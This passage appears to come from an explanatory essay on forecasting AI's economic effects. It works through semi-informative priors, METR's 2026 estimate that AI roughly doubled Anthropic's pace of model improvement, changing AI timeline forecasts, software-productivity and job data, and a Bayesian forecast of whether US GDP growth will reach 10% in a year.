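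Most predictions that an upheaval will come by a certain date fail, which would make a forecast for 2027 very doubtful. But AI has a shorter history of failed forecasts than people often suggest. Karnofsky cites a review that found only one real peak of hype about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973. Expectations were too high then, but the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks, and forecasts of AI capabilities since 2022 have mostly been too low.

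Predictions of no change can fail too. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would not have taken many jobs outside a few fields, substantially sped up software projects, or produced important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. The prediction about jobs has held up so far, but the one about breakthroughs failed in 2026 if mathematics counts as science.

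**Current trends in AI.** METR's estimates of the longest software tasks that AI models can complete, as listed in the newsletter Understanding AI, rose from about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The length grew 1,440-fold in 39 months, doubling every 3.7 months on average. At that rate, models would handle tasks that take a person a working month by about spring 2027. However, these are tidy tasks with clear answers, and the trend measures what models can do rather than what the economy produces.

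**Past accelerations in growth.** Over thousands of years, economic growth has mostly sped up. Karnofsky describes an analysis that extends this pattern and projects "explosive" growth, above 30% a year, between 2043 and 2065. At 30% an economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. However, the estimates for ancient economies are rough, and growth has been fairly steady for the past 200 years. Karnofsky presented the analysis as a reason to keep an open mind rather than as a forecast, and said the steadiness of recent growth made him especially sceptical of dates before 2036.

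The choice between these classes depends largely on whether AI can do the work of adapting companies to AI. If it can redesign a company's procedures, test the new ones and train the staff, it removes some of the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity. If people still have to do this work, the history of electricity is a better guide than the trend in task lengths.

### Semi-informative priors

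In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to find a starting probability that used almost no information about AI itself. Davidson's report on "semi-informative priors" asks what someone should believe who knows only how long people have been trying to build human-level AI, how much effort they have put in, and that they haven't succeeded. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next year is

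1 / (1/f + n)

where f is the chance of success in the first year of trying and n is the number of years without success. Each failure lowers the chance a little, because it suggests that the problem is hard. Laplace's rule is the special case where f is one half.

A first-year chance of a half would be absurd for human-level AI. Suppose f is 1/300. Researchers founded the field in 1956, so by 2021 they had gone 65 years without success:

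1 / (300 + 65) = 1/365 ≈ 0.27%

To get the chance over several years, multiply the chances of failing in each of them. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of m further failures is

(1/f + n − 1) / (1/f + n + m − 1)

For the 15 years to 2036 this is 364/379, or 96%, which leaves a 4% chance of success.

| First-year chance f | Chance in the next year | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.61% | 8.4% |
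| 1/300 | 0.27% | 4.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 1.4% |

The answer depends heavily on f, which forecasters have to guess by comparing AI with other ambitious research goals. It also depends on how they measure effort. Davidson's report considered calendar years, researchers' time and computing power, and the last two were growing quickly. If the next 15 years contained as much effort as the previous 65, m would be 65 instead of 15 and the chance by 2036 would be about 15%. According to Karnofsky, the report's best estimates in 2021 were 8% by 2036 (with a range of 1–18%), 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

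The method leaves out any progress short of complete success. A forecaster who applied the simple version today would set n to 70 and lower the yearly chance from 1/365 to 1/370. In the five years since the original estimate, AI systems became able to write software and prove famous conjectures, but the formula counts those years as five more failures. It also doesn't estimate how the economy would respond to success. Its main use is to show that a forecast of a 10% or 20% chance of success within a few decades doesn't need extraordinary evidence.

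### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, evidence about AI research itself changed forecasters' views the most. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

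The main published measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
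| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR's judgement is more credible because it took no payment and its staff had not expected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

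In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a doubled pace of AI progress implies that AI is helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

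Cotra's final estimate is around ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which lends her estimate some support, but Lifland and colleagues warn that such self-reports may be too optimistic. Cotra's figure would also fall sharply if the overall speed-up were 1.4 instead of 2.

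### Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a possible feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, the extra labour speeds up research as a whole, and faster research produces better models. Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, concluded that the first link was much stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind only slightly about the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. The METR report is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power limits the speed-up. Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

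The AI Futures Project is more confident, but its forecasts have changed a lot. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) record two of the revisions. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario in which AI overtakes the best human coders in March 2027 |
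| About January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029: 50% |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 |

Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, but if one report can bring a forecast forward by more than a year, another could push it back. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The group now thinks METR's figures imply a speedup of that size. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong but have not settled on why.

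The *AI 2027* forecasters now use several methods, most of which give dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on data from one company over about a year. Lunt criticised the original forecasts as guesses combined with elaborate mathematics. The newer methods use more data, but the forecasters still have to judge how good a superhuman AI researcher must be and whether the recent trend will hold.

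Responding to an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's research AI now handles, Narayanan argues that delegating tasks is not the same as automating a process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He says people will remain a bottleneck because they will still do the work that nobody can specify as a task. METR's assessment partly answers this, since it measured how fast the models improved instead of how many tasks AI did. But it did so mostly on tasks with clear answers, where Narayanan would expect AI to do best.

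### What has happened in ordinary businesses

Software companies have adopted AI faster than almost anyone else, so they are the best early test of its economic effects. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Coding activity rose by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) add in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that lines of code rose eightfold.

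Their explanation is that engineers first decide what to build, then build it, and then check it and take responsibility for it. AI has mostly sped up the middle part. If coding takes a share s of an engineer's time and AI makes it k times as fast, total output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If coding takes 26% of developers' time and becomes 8 times faster, output rises by about 30%, which matches the figure for releases. Narayanan and Kapoor cite studies in which coding takes anywhere from 9% to 61% of developers' time, so 26% is plausible. At that share, even instant coding would raise output by only about 35%.

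That supports their claim that better coding models alone will change little, but not their stronger claim that improvements in AI can't overcome the other bottlenecks. If AI also halved the time engineers spend on deciding and checking, output would be about 2.5 times its original level. The results at Anthropic suggest something like this may be happening there. Its staff use stronger, unreleased models and far more computing power than a typical developer on GitHub, so both sets of findings could be right.

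Jobs have changed less than headlines suggest. When the technology company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its founder credited AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was short of money. New York State asks companies that file notice of mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, and its notice covered 46 of roughly 25,000 workers. Companies may be reluctant to admit on an official form that AI was a cause, but 59% of American hiring managers in a survey said they emphasise AI when explaining cuts because it sounds better than a lack of money.

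Layoffs are also a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, since companies can hire fewer people instead. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor find this reassuring, partly because the method misses people who become self-employed. Yet after three years, a gap of that size would leave about 9% fewer software engineering jobs than without AI.

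Revenue is the strongest economic evidence for fast change. At the end of 2025, the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about 0.1% of American GDP. People who expect significant change before superintelligence put AI companies' revenue in 2026 at around 0.4% of GDP and say it has been tripling every year. Three more years of tripling would bring it to nearly 11%. However, growth this fast rarely lasts, and revenue measures what customers pay, which may be more or less than the value of the extra output they get.

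### A worked forecast

Suppose we want to forecast whether real US GDP will grow by at least 10% in any calendar year from 2027 to 2035. It never did between 1948 and 2025, when the highest growth was 8.7%, in 1950. Given those 78 years without such growth, Laplace's rule gives about a 10% chance of it over the next nine. Davidson's formula, with f set to 1/300, gives 2.3%. The lower figure seems the better guide because growth has seldom come close to 10%, so this forecast starts at 3%.

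The choice of period also matters. Starting in 1930 adds five years of growth above 10%, all during the recovery from the Depression or the mobilisation for the Second World War. Five years out of 96 would imply a chance of nearly 40% of at least one such year in nine. Those episodes put millions of idle workers and factories to use, so they are poor precedents for an economy near full employment, but they show that such growth is physically possible.

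Each ratio below is a guess at how much more likely the evidence is if a 10% year is coming than if it isn't, given the evidence in the rows above it.

| Evidence | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | | 3% |
| AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic | 4 | 11% |
| AI is proving major theorems and completing long software tasks | 2 | 20% |
| AI revenue is tripling every year | 1.5 | 27% |
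| Software releases are up only 30%, and few workers have lost jobs to AI | 0.6 | 18% |

The METR assessment affects the forecast most. Without it, the forecast would be about 5%, and a reader who gave the assessment a ratio of 2 because of the redactions would end at 10%. The theorems get a ratio of only 2 because they reflect the same improvement in AI as the assessment. Treating them as separate evidence, with a ratio of 4, would raise the forecast to 31%. The evidence from businesses gets a ratio only a little below 1 because AI's effects would probably be small at this stage even if rapid growth were on the way.

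The result is very sensitive to the starting figure and to the combined strength of the evidence, which is about 7 in the table above.

| Starting figure | Evidence ratio of 2 | Evidence ratio of 7 | Evidence ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 17% |
| 3% | 6% | 18% | 38% |
| 10% | 18% | 44% | 69% |

A forecaster can check the 18% by separately estimating the probability that AI will be able to do nearly all office work by the end of 2032 and the probability that growth would then reach 10% in time. The numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts by the people discussed above.

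| Assumptions | AI can do the work by 2032 | 10% growth if it can | 10% growth if it can't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI soon, fast adoption | 90% | 60% | 2% | 54% |
| Capable AI soon, slow adoption | 90% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Capable AI later, fast adoption | 35% | 60% | 2% | 22% |
| In between on both | 60% | 30% | 2% | 19% |

Someone who agrees with the AI Futures Project about AI and with Narayanan and Kapoor about businesses should therefore give a probability near 5%. Another benchmark record would barely change that estimate, but a sharp rise in software releases or official productivity figures would change it a lot.

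AI's effect on annual growth depends heavily on how fast it is adopted. Suppose AI makes 40% of the economy's work ten times as productive and leaves the other 60% unchanged. If people still want the two kinds of output in the same proportions, work that once took 100 hours takes 64, and total output can rise by 56%. If that rise takes five years, it adds about 9 percentage points a year to normal growth of around 2%, bringing growth above 10%, but if it takes 15 years, it adds only about 3 points a year.

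This question could resolve No even if AI changed the economy substantially. If growth were 6% a year from 2027 through 2035, the economy would end up about 40% larger than with 2% growth, yet no single year would come near 10%. The question could also resolve Yes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a rebound from a deep slump.
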